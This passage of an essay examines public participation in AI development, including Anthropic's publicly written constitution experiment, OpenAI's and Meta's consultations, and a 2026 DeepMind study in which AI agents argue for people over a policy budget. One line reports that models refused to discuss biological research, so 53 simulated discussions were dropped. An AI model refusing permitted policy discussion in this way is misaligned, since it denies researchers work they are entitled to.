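Beforehand, the Collective Intelligence Project had said on its *Alignment Assemblies* page that the results would inform model evaluations and release criteria. OpenAI had promised only to consider and respond. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the meeting and wrote a two-paragraph response. It agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, listed work it already had under way and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. It did not name a new test, a deadline or a condition for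 releasing a model. When Britain's research council consulted the public on nanomedicine, anyone could compare the ranking with the call for proposals that followed, but OpenAI's response included nothing as definite to compare with the recommendations.

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic made more direct use of public input later that year. The company trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Its employees had compiled the list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the many separate choices by paid raters that the older training method relies on. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project reported the results of training a model on a list from the public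 instead.

For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race. Participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots who knew nothing about it had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The team thought this requirement would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. However, hearing of a product takes much less interest than recently discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

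Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person, although both published accounts give 34.

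The team then turned the statements into principles:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements.
2. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for agreement across both groups.
3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
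4. They merged statements that made the same point, and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), Anthropic's public-input exercise produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own list.

The score in the second step, called group-aware consensus, is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees:

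score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and get in. If 98% of the larger group agreed with a statement but only 65% of the smaller group did, overall support would still be about 86%, because the groups had roughly 700 and 400 members. But the score would be only 0.64, and the statement would fail. The larger group therefore could not simply outvote the smaller one.

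This gives less protection to minorities who don't vote as a separate group. If one person in ten in each group rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement scores 0.81 and is included, even if the people who objected are those it affects most. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule.

The method also left out the hardest disagreements. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution did not address the conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. That may be tolerable in rules for a chatbot, but dividing a research budget requires trade-offs, and a list of things nearly everyone likes would not help people make them.

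### Training on the public's principles

The researchers used a method called Constitutional AI. They started with a large set of prompts, many designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, a model produced two responses and a grading model picked the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards responses with higher scores.

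The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. It used the same pre-training data, human feedback, prompts, settings and number of training steps for both, so any difference should come from the constitutions. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model that Anthropic sold at the time. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, says the team chose this size to work quickly and stay within its compute budget.

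About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The table compares the two models.

| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
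| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ), nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The bias test measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a text does not give enough information to answer a question. The model with the public's constitution relied on stereotypes less in every category, and the gap was especially large for disability and physical appearance. That constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small.

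The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The gap in harmlessness means that they would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that this gap was only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant differences. The public's constitution made the model somewhat less biased without making it less capable, but may have made it slightly less harmless.

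The two models also differed in style. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. On political survey questions, however, the model with the public's constitution declined more often. Although a sample of the public wrote its constitution, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum.

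The experiment had several weaknesses. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. They also used the same prompts for both models, although some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake. Participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might have produced more considered views.

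The invitation asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and some participants may have expected their rules to govern Anthropic's commercial chatbot. The company reported in its model card for Claude 3 (2024) that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its commercial models' constitution. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. A small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public, as the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

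### OpenAI's ten teams

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave $100,000 each to 10 outside teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the teams learned. Some found that people's views changed from one day to the next, so a single consultation could soon be out of date. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans supported.

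One of the ten projects, Recursive Public, gave participants unusual freedom by first asking them what the priorities for governing AI should be. The most disputed matters went on to a second discussion. Its organisers came from the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a civic group that has helped bring public input into Taiwanese legislation. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) report in *Recursive Public* that the international, youth and Taiwanese groups had 1,067 members in total, but that just over 700 people took part online. Members voted on statements using Polis, and about 40 people in Taiwan also met in person.

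People agreed about broad priorities much more than about specific rules. In the general discussion, 307 of 389 statements (79%) got at least 70% agreement. When the Taiwanese group discussed how AI should handle conflicts between human rights and local culture or law, 43 of 75 statements (57%) reached that level. In the youth group, which discussed much the same question, only 2 of 51 (4%) did. The groups contained different people, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

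Some participants raised issues that bear much more directly on training commitments than a chatbot's behavior does. They worried that AI would concentrate power in a few companies or states. By 68 votes to 5, they agreed that the governance of AI should consider its energy demands and the building of infrastructure. But the international group was not typical of the public, since its members were self-selected through newsletters, social media and personal contacts, and about half of them worked in or around AI.

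The vTaiwan process usually leads to the Taiwanese parliament, but this project ended without a decision, and the organisers sent the results to OpenAI. They concluded that future deliberations would mean little unless they were tied to outcomes that mattered to the participants.

OpenAI set up its Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 the company compared public views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts each. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

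OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. The effect was clearer than that of the 2023 risk exercise. But participants never saw the proposed changes, and the company warned that it was less likely to change the document's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that participants judged each response without weighing one principle against another.

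### Deliberation at Meta and Stanford

Meta's exercises most closely resemble the mini-publics described in earlier sections. Meta held its first Community Forum, on harassment in its virtual-reality products, in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Landemore says nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in small online groups. Meta held two more forums, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024.

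Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the October 2024 exercise. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. They read background material with arguments on both sides, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. About 1,000 others answered the same surveys without deliberating, so the researchers could check whether the discussion had changed people's minds.

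Participants wanted control over what an agent remembers about them and openness about the tasks it carries out. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew. In several countries they also became much more positive about AI. In Turkey, the share who used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the forum. Greater enthusiasm may be a reasonable response to better information, but it is also good for Meta's business, so outsiders have a reason to check the briefing material. Stanford's summary does not report any change that Meta made as a result of the forum.

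In November 2025, Stanford brought together Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft for a forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies listed. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing material, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected privacy and asked for approval before completing an action.

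Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of areas the company already focused on, so outsiders can't tell whether the public's advice had any effect. The same was true of NASA's asteroid forums. The organisers planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

### Interviewing 81,000 people

In December 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* says the participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people took part over seven days and that Anthropic published the results in March 2026.

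Interviews like these can turn up experiences that nobody would think to put in a questionnaire. One American user said Claude had helped identify an illness that doctors had misdiagnosed for more than nine years. The number of languages also matters, because OpenAI's 2025 survey included only people who could read English.

The interviews were not deliberation, because each person spoke alone to a piece of software, without hearing witnesses or having to answer someone who disagreed. By contrast, at Stanford's multi-company forum, people who did not trust agents with money worked out which safeguards would change their minds. An interviewer can ask about safeguards too, but can't show whether the person would keep their view after hearing other people's objections. Collecting 81,000 separate wishes also does not set priorities among them. If one user wants a cure for cancer and another wants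 less paperwork, somebody still has to decide how much research each wish deserves. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and Anthropic decided what to do with them.

Anthropic interviewed many people, but all of them already used Claude, so the group was not representative. It left out people who avoid AI or cannot afford it. Anthropic says that its interviews "help shape how we build Claude", which is too general for an outsider to check.

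### When the companies asked

The table arranges the exercises by the earliest stage of development each could have affected. The placement is approximate because a company can apply what it learns about one model to the next.

| Stage | Exercise | What participants could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before research | None | Nothing |
| Before training | Anthropic's public constitution | The later training of a test model that had already gone through pre-training |
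| Before release | The 2023 risk exercise with OpenAI | Which risks OpenAI tests for |
| After release | Democratic Inputs, including Recursive Public | Methods for setting rules, and advice to OpenAI |
| After release | OpenAI's Model Spec survey | Written rules for its models |
| After release | Meta's forums and Stanford's multi-company forum | The design of products and AI agents |
| After release | Anthropic's interviews | Anthropic's general understanding of its users |

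The 2023 risk exercise touched on research priorities, since deciding which risks to measure is part of deciding what safety researchers should do. But it covered tests for language models, not how much money or compute safety should get compared with new capabilities. A Google DeepMind experiment in 2026 covered how to divide a safety budget, though AI agents spoke for the people concerned.

The companies had practical reasons to ask the public about behaviour. Rules for behaviour are easy to change because they affect only the later stages of training, and people can judge a chatbot's answer without the confidential information they would need to discuss research plans. But this also means the companies asked for advice mainly where following it would require little of them.

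### Participation for show

Critics charge that such exercises let companies claim public approval while keeping every important decision for themselves. The trade publication VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI's grant programme was more than public relations. Landemore, who advised that programme, wrote in 2026 that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. She has asked the heads of the largest companies to help hold a global consultation. She thinks Anthropic has already shown that public input works and lacks only the will to use it.

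People who ran the exercises make some of the same criticisms. In a review after its first nine months, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that most such processes, including its own, were advisory, depended on voluntary commitments and created little accountability. Huang and colleagues said their work did not address public input into a company's governance, and worried that it might distract from it.

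AI companies have a motive for seeking legitimacy, since only 15% of Americans in recent polling by Anthropic said they trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. OpenAI says that one goal of its Model Spec work is to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. This motive need not be cynical, since a company might earn legitimacy by sharing decisions. So far, no company has given participants the power to make a decision, and the strongest commitment in any of these exercises was OpenAI's promise in 2023 to respond.

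The companies' main reply is that public input makes their products better. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said after Stanford's multi-company forum that technology serves people better "when it's grounded in their feedback and expectations". Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for this. It compared two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the model with the public's constitution showed less bias. Landemore also cites it as proof that public input can improve a model. But it was one experiment with a small gain, and it concerned models' behaviour, so it does not show that the public would improve a research agenda.

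A better product does not answer the complaint about power either. Carmakers ask drivers about seats and dashboards without giving them a say in running the company. The AI companies' stronger defence is how much they disclosed. Anthropic and its partners published their data and described their own doubtful choices, and OpenAI released its data and admitted rejecting some proposals. Outsiders can therefore check much of the work, which suggests that publicity was not the only aim.

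Older research suggests that organisation and cost also kept participation small. In *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues reported on 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts about commercial AI labs. Interviewees believed in public participation but said it was expensive and scattered within companies, and that some worried about exploiting participants. Labs also had little incentive to be open about it, and because their models were general-purpose, they had no clear setting in which to consult people. They therefore took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions.

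Those interviews date from before most of the exercises described here, and some of the obstacles have since changed. Technical difficulty was still an obstacle in Anthropic's experiment, whose team doubted it could have trained the model without close help from the method's inventors. Cost is now less of an obstacle, at least to collecting opinions. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in a week in 2025, and a forum for a few hundred is a minor expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. If companies still do not ask the public about research priorities, the more likely reason is that they do not want to give up control of them.

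## AI agents that speak for people in dividing a safety budget, 2026

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked people to divide money between competing aims, which the AI companies' earlier exercises had not done. AI agents interviewed people about AI policy and then argued for them over a budget. All eight authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and one is also affiliated with the University of Chicago.

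They hope such agents will let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, possibly including ones that require expertise to follow or depend on information a company will not publish. Plans for a large training run usually have both problems, so the idea matters for frontier AI research even though the study did not test it there.

### How the agents divide the money

The process has three steps:

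1. An agent asks a person how to split the money among four priorities, then asks two follow-up questions.
2. The agent joins a text discussion with four others, each representing someone else. Every agent sends one message per round.
3. After each round, another agent, called the Policy Writer, drafts a division of the money. Its last draft is the result.

The agents had instructions not to invent opinions for the people they represented or accept a proposal on their behalf. They could change what they argued for if the discussion gave them a good reason.

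The researchers first tried the method without a budget. In 1,000 simulated discussions, agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents that work together with little supervision. The Policy Writer ended every discussion at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on a public website where agents write and rank joint statements for their users. The winning statements appealed to many agents but rarely specified who should do what.

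A fixed budget makes agreement harder, because more money for one priority means less for another. The table summarises the six topics that Anthis and colleagues used.

| Topic | The four priorities |
|---|---|
| Biological research | Holding developers responsible for bioweapons made with their AI; freedom for scientists; new treatments; tight restrictions |
| Cybersecurity | Securing computer systems with AI; making companies pay for attacks that use their AI; certification; protective tools for the public |
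| Deepfakes | Detection tools; teaching people to spot fakes; punishing those who post them; a right to have them removed |
| The economy | Growth; laws that protect human work; higher taxes on AI companies; a universal basic income |
| Education | AI tools for all students; limits on AI so that students learn independently; protection from harm; lessons about AI |
| Privacy | Consent before companies use personal data; limits on government surveillance; using as little data as possible; ownership of one's data |

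None of these topics covers how much compute a developer should give to safety, or what its next model is for. Several priorities are also laws rather than things to fund. It isn't clear how a government would spend 30% of a budget on requiring consent, so the percentages are better read as a measure of importance than as a spending plan.

### What gives an agent influence

The researchers ran 6,000 simulated discussions to find out whose wishes shaped the result. They kept 5,947 and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. The people in these discussions were 368 fictional characters, or personas, that a language model had written to reflect the American population.

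The researchers measured influence by comparing the division a persona wanted with the one the group produced:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between wish and result)

Suppose a persona wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity score is 80, meaning that 80% of the money goes where the persona wanted it. An equal split would give this persona a score of 80 even if its agent had said nothing, so a high score alone does not show influence.

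The researchers therefore randomly varied the agents' instructions to see which ones raised the score. They used five models from different companies, then repeated the test in 6,000 discussions with five of Google's Gemini models. The sizes in the table come from the second test.

| What varied | Effect on influence | Size with Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages, from about 5 to 100 words | Longer messages raised it | 0.36 points per 10 words |
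| Cooperation, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Less cooperation raised it | 0.34 points per step |
| Stating the persona's own percentages | Raised it | 2.45 points |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages | Raised it, but no more than honest ones | 2.12 points |
| Place in the speaking order | Speaking later raised it | 0.44 points per place |
| Emotional or analytical style | No significant effect | None |
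| Underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least | 1.28 points between the highest and lowest Gemini model |

These effects look small, but the benefit of being represented at all was also small. In the Gemini test, the average similarity was 75.0 for a persona's own group and 68.8 for groups it had no part in, a gain of 6.2 points. If the effect of length is steady, an agent that wrote 100 words instead of 5 would add another 3.4 points, more than half of that gain.

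The method is meant to reward good arguments, so it is awkward that length mattered and analytical style did not, although an emotional appeal can also contain a good reason. Human groups have a similar problem with people who talk too much. Organisers can limit message length, as the researchers did when they brought in real participants, and rotate the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to control. If everyone tells their agent not to compromise, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse.

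### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers then recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 who finished, 68 failed an attention check, which left 746. Each person tried three processes in random order, on three different topics:

- **Direct discussion:** the person wrote their own messages in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people.
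- **Agent representatives:** an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion.
- **Single AI:** the Policy Writer interviewed the person, considered four simulated interviews as well and divided the money by itself.

Participants preferred direct discussion, which they rated 7.6 out of 10 on average, to having AI agents argue for them (6.9) or leaving everything to a single AI (6.1).

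Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, on which satisfaction was 0.26 standard deviations higher with agents than with the single AI, and 0.38 higher with direct discussion. Dividing 0.26 by 0.38 gives 68%. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two measures of satisfaction.

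| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The result for fairness is better, with no significant difference between agents and direct discussion. For satisfaction, 58% is probably the best single figure, because people gave those ratings after trying all three processes.

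These percentages all depend on what counts as full participation, which here meant talking to four chatbots. No participant discussed the budget with another person. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agent representatives with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried such a discussion. A citizens' assembly would be a much more demanding comparison.

Participants also revised their own budgets, moving an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small. Some of each shift may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody in the experiment divided the budget twice without a discussion in between. People with an agent could follow its discussion and rated it as it went along, so they also saw the other side's arguments.

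No real budget depended on the outcome, and people may object much less to being spoken for when nothing is at stake. Even so, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a process. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative viewed being represented more favorably, relative to speaking for themselves. This would give users a reason to ask for stubborn agents, and stubbornness also gave agents more influence over the budget.

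Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played every agent in this experiment, and Google has an interest in finding that its models can represent the public. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the favourable results. An independent team would still need to repeat the experiment, preferably with human discussions and a real budget.

### Confidential and technical decisions

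The most ambitious claim for agents is that they could take part where citizens cannot. A developer will not show thousands of people its plans for an unreleased model, and few of them would have time to study the plans. But it might let their agents read the documents on its computers and release only the final division of the money. Participants were also most excited about getting help with technical discussions. Anthis and colleagues tested neither use. Their topics were public and worded so that people without technical knowledge could understand them.

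Suppose again that a developer is deciding whether to give safety work 5% or 20% of its research compute. A nurse tells her agent that she wants 20%. The agent reads in an internal company document that the safety team could not use more than 8%, and it settles for that. If the document is accurate, she might have agreed. If the company left out projects the team had asked for, it has misled her agent. She sees only the 8%, so she cannot tell which happened.

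Outsiders could not check the reasoning of a human panel that met in confidence either, but its members could complain in public that the company had withheld something, or resign, as two panel members did over the British dialogue on GM food. An agent running on the company's computers can do neither unless the company allows it. Independent auditors could read the discussion and check the documents, but the public would then have to rely on them, and the process would be more like an inspection than public deliberation.

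Secrecy would also prevent the nurse from learning anything by keeping the discussion from them. In the experiment, people whose agents spoke for them could read the discussion, and they changed their views almost as much as people who spoke for themselves. The 13.9-point shift is therefore no evidence that people would learn from a confidential discussion.

This loss is central to the argument of Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, against letting AI stand in for citizens. They want AI to translate, summarise and help people express themselves, while people do the reasoning. In their view, deliberation is valuable because people reflect on their own opinions and justify them to each other, and citizens who leave this to a machine may become worse at it. They also think satisfaction is a poor test of deliberation, since users may prefer agreement to a useful challenge. On that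 view, a rating of 6.9 out of 10 shows that people found the process acceptable, but not that it led them to better judgements.

Anthis and colleagues also say agents should amplify human input rather than replace it. They go further than Enríquez and colleagues because they think AI is advancing too fast for people to attend every discussion. Without agents, many decisions may realistically get no public input at all. This is a reasonable argument for using agents as an extra source of advice, but a weaker one for telling the public it has been consulted.

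### Whether agents stay faithful to people

People can correct an agent only if they look at what it has written. Low and colleagues studied this on Habermolt, their public website, where agents can join discussions while their users are away. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one, though some of the others may have had nothing to correct. A correction changed what the agent would write in future, but not its earlier contributions to similar discussions.

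The opinions were also more alike when agents worked from stored notes instead of interviewing the user on the topic. On a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1, opinions written from notes had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The interview sample was small, at 33 opinions, but the result suggests that agents are most likely to lose what is particular about each person's view when they speak without asking first, which is also when they save people the most time.

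Participants in the DeepMind experiment, who did have an interview on each topic, generally felt that their agents represented them accurately. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents predicted people's policy choices better than their political orientation did. However, Enríquez and colleagues point to experiments in which two chatbots were equally slanted, but people judged the one that agreed with them to be unbiased and the one that disagreed to be biased. A person's approval of their agent is therefore useful evidence of its accuracy but needs an outside check.

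Agents also have to respond to new arguments as their person would. Wali and Tayyab tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) by simulating America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated. They gave five models the event's briefing. The human participants had become less hostile to the other party, by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Personas played by GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and one barely moved. These models are older than the ones in the DeepMind study, and in the main test they read the briefing without the voters' discussion. Still, an agent that adjusts its position on an absent person's behalf could make any of these errors.

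Simulating a whole population is even harder. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 simulated Koreans with national surveys on eight questions. The simulated groups differed from the real ones by an average of 29 points. Where the surveys showed one group supporting a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

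The simulated citizens then discussed the questions in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion when the agents could not see one another's messages, so most of the change did not come from persuasion. The researchers also built agents from the survey answers of 498 people connected with a real Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors. These agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

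This evidence counts most heavily against asking simulated citizens what the public wants, and less against using agents that have interviewed a real person. But the DeepMind study also relied on simulation. Its influence test included no real people, and personas supplied four of the five positions in each human participant's discussion. The researchers did not present these personas as forecasts of how people would behave. The finding that longer messages have more influence therefore describes how these models interact, and the budgets they produced are weak evidence of what Americans want.

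### Agents that prepare people to deliberate

Simulated discussion can be useful even when the agents don't represent anyone. Jang and colleagues found that their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. They suggest using agents to raise arguments rather than to predict opinion. For example, before a mini-public met to discuss a developer's safety budget, organisers could have agents debate a draft of the briefing to find objections it didn't address. A poor simulation would then waste some of the members' time but would not distort their vote.

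*Agora* (2026) describes a system in which people practise finding consensus with AI personas based on human voices, so that the people themselves learn how to do it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) sets out a method for representing politicians instead of citizens by reconstructing their positions from legislative records. Anyone can compare such an agent with the politician's public record, whereas only the interviewee can check an agent based on a private interview.

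## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to let the public set the pace

In the Google DeepMind study, participants could move money between priorities, but nobody asked them how fast AI should advance. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the public a say in the pace, or in whether companies should build the most powerful systems at all. Most come from people who want AI to advance more slowly, though an informed public might disagree with them.

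### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The statement, given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

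Because both conditions must hold, the public could keep the ban in place but could not lift it alone. The ban would also continue if nobody consulted the public. Developers now gain nothing by seeking consent, because a training run goes ahead unless someone stops it, but under the ban they would have to seek consent if they wanted to build superintelligence.

The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A poll would be the cheapest test, and the organisers already have one. It found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A developer could later commission a poll with different wording and announce the opposite result. Few respondents to either poll would have studied the subject. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polling "can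 do only so much" because it gives only a broad idea of how people would judge different proposals. The threshold is also a problem, because campaigners who cite 64% as strong support for a ban could hardly accept 51% as enough to lift it.

A referendum's result would be harder to dispute, since every voter could take part and both sides could campaign. But no electorate includes everyone superintelligence would affect. American voters could approve a training run that Kenyans and Brazilians had no say in. Voters also could not attach conditions to a yes-or-no vote, such as a limit on who may use the system.

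Members of a citizens' assembly could hear scientists argue about safety before deciding, and they could attach conditions. However, "buy-in" suggests that millions of people accept the decision, and the approval of a hundred informed people does not show that. Ireland dealt with this in its abortion debate by holding an assembly and then a referendum. A similar test for superintelligence might use an assembly to set the terms and then national votes, with a threshold that organisers fix in advance.

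Any of these tests would have to come before training, when developers cannot be certain what a run will produce. A law forbidding unapproved "superintelligence" would therefore need a measurable trigger, as a stage gate does, and the public would be approving a system that nobody had yet seen.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Hélène Landemore, the Yale political theorist who criticised the companies' public-input exercises, proposed a worldwide consultation on AI. She was responding to a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, which urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Landemore had been arguing for a larger public role for some time, for example in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

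Given a few years, Landemore would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She fears there may be less time, so she divides the work into three tiers and starts with the fastest.

| Tier | What happens | What it adds | Time she allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | AI models ask people worldwide what they want from AI and draft a short common statement | Speed and reach | "Within months" |
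| Online deliberation | People discuss the questions with each other in real time, with AI facilitators | Human checks on the draft and its reasons | Longer than the first tier, with no figure |
| Citizens' assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly | A text that can confirm, amend or replace the earlier ones | Part of a process lasting several years |

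If time runs out, the first draft remains. If it doesn't, the slower tiers correct that draft before it becomes permanent.

Landemore would run the first tier on the companies' own chatbots, because nobody else can reach so many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Gemini has more than 900 million and Meta's assistant has about a billion. These groups overlap, and billions of people use none of the three. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is not very reassuring, because women lived under those constitutions for generations before the correction, and Landemore's reason for hurrying is that there may be little time to correct anything.

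She also warns that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared the values of 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries, and found that the models often held more extreme views than the average respondent. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. If such a model summarised what people had said, it could move the summary towards its own views. Landemore suggests three partial remedies:

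- Organisers could report results by region, so that differences over data privacy, for example, stay visible.
- Several models could argue over the draft and leave a record of the positions they gave up.
- Researchers could use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check how it reached its summary.

Landemore acknowledges that a few companies would still control all the models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) objects that a single firm already trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and changes the rules for its users without asking them. In the first tier, that firm would also collect opinions about itself. Some users will want it to stop building AI, and the organisers of the 2023 risk exercise with OpenAI removed a statement of that kind. An independent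 body would therefore need to set the questions and keep the original answers. Landemore wants the United Nations (UN) to convene the final global assembly so that the companies do not end up owning a process they started.

Landemore compares the legal force of the final text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. She concedes that governments violate the Declaration every day, but says it gained real weight over decades. The plan, which begins with an emergency consultation, would therefore depend on influence that builds very slowly.

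Her questions for the public are about what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. None is directly about how fast AI should advance, but she published an essay on that subject a month later with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

### Racing as a stag hunt

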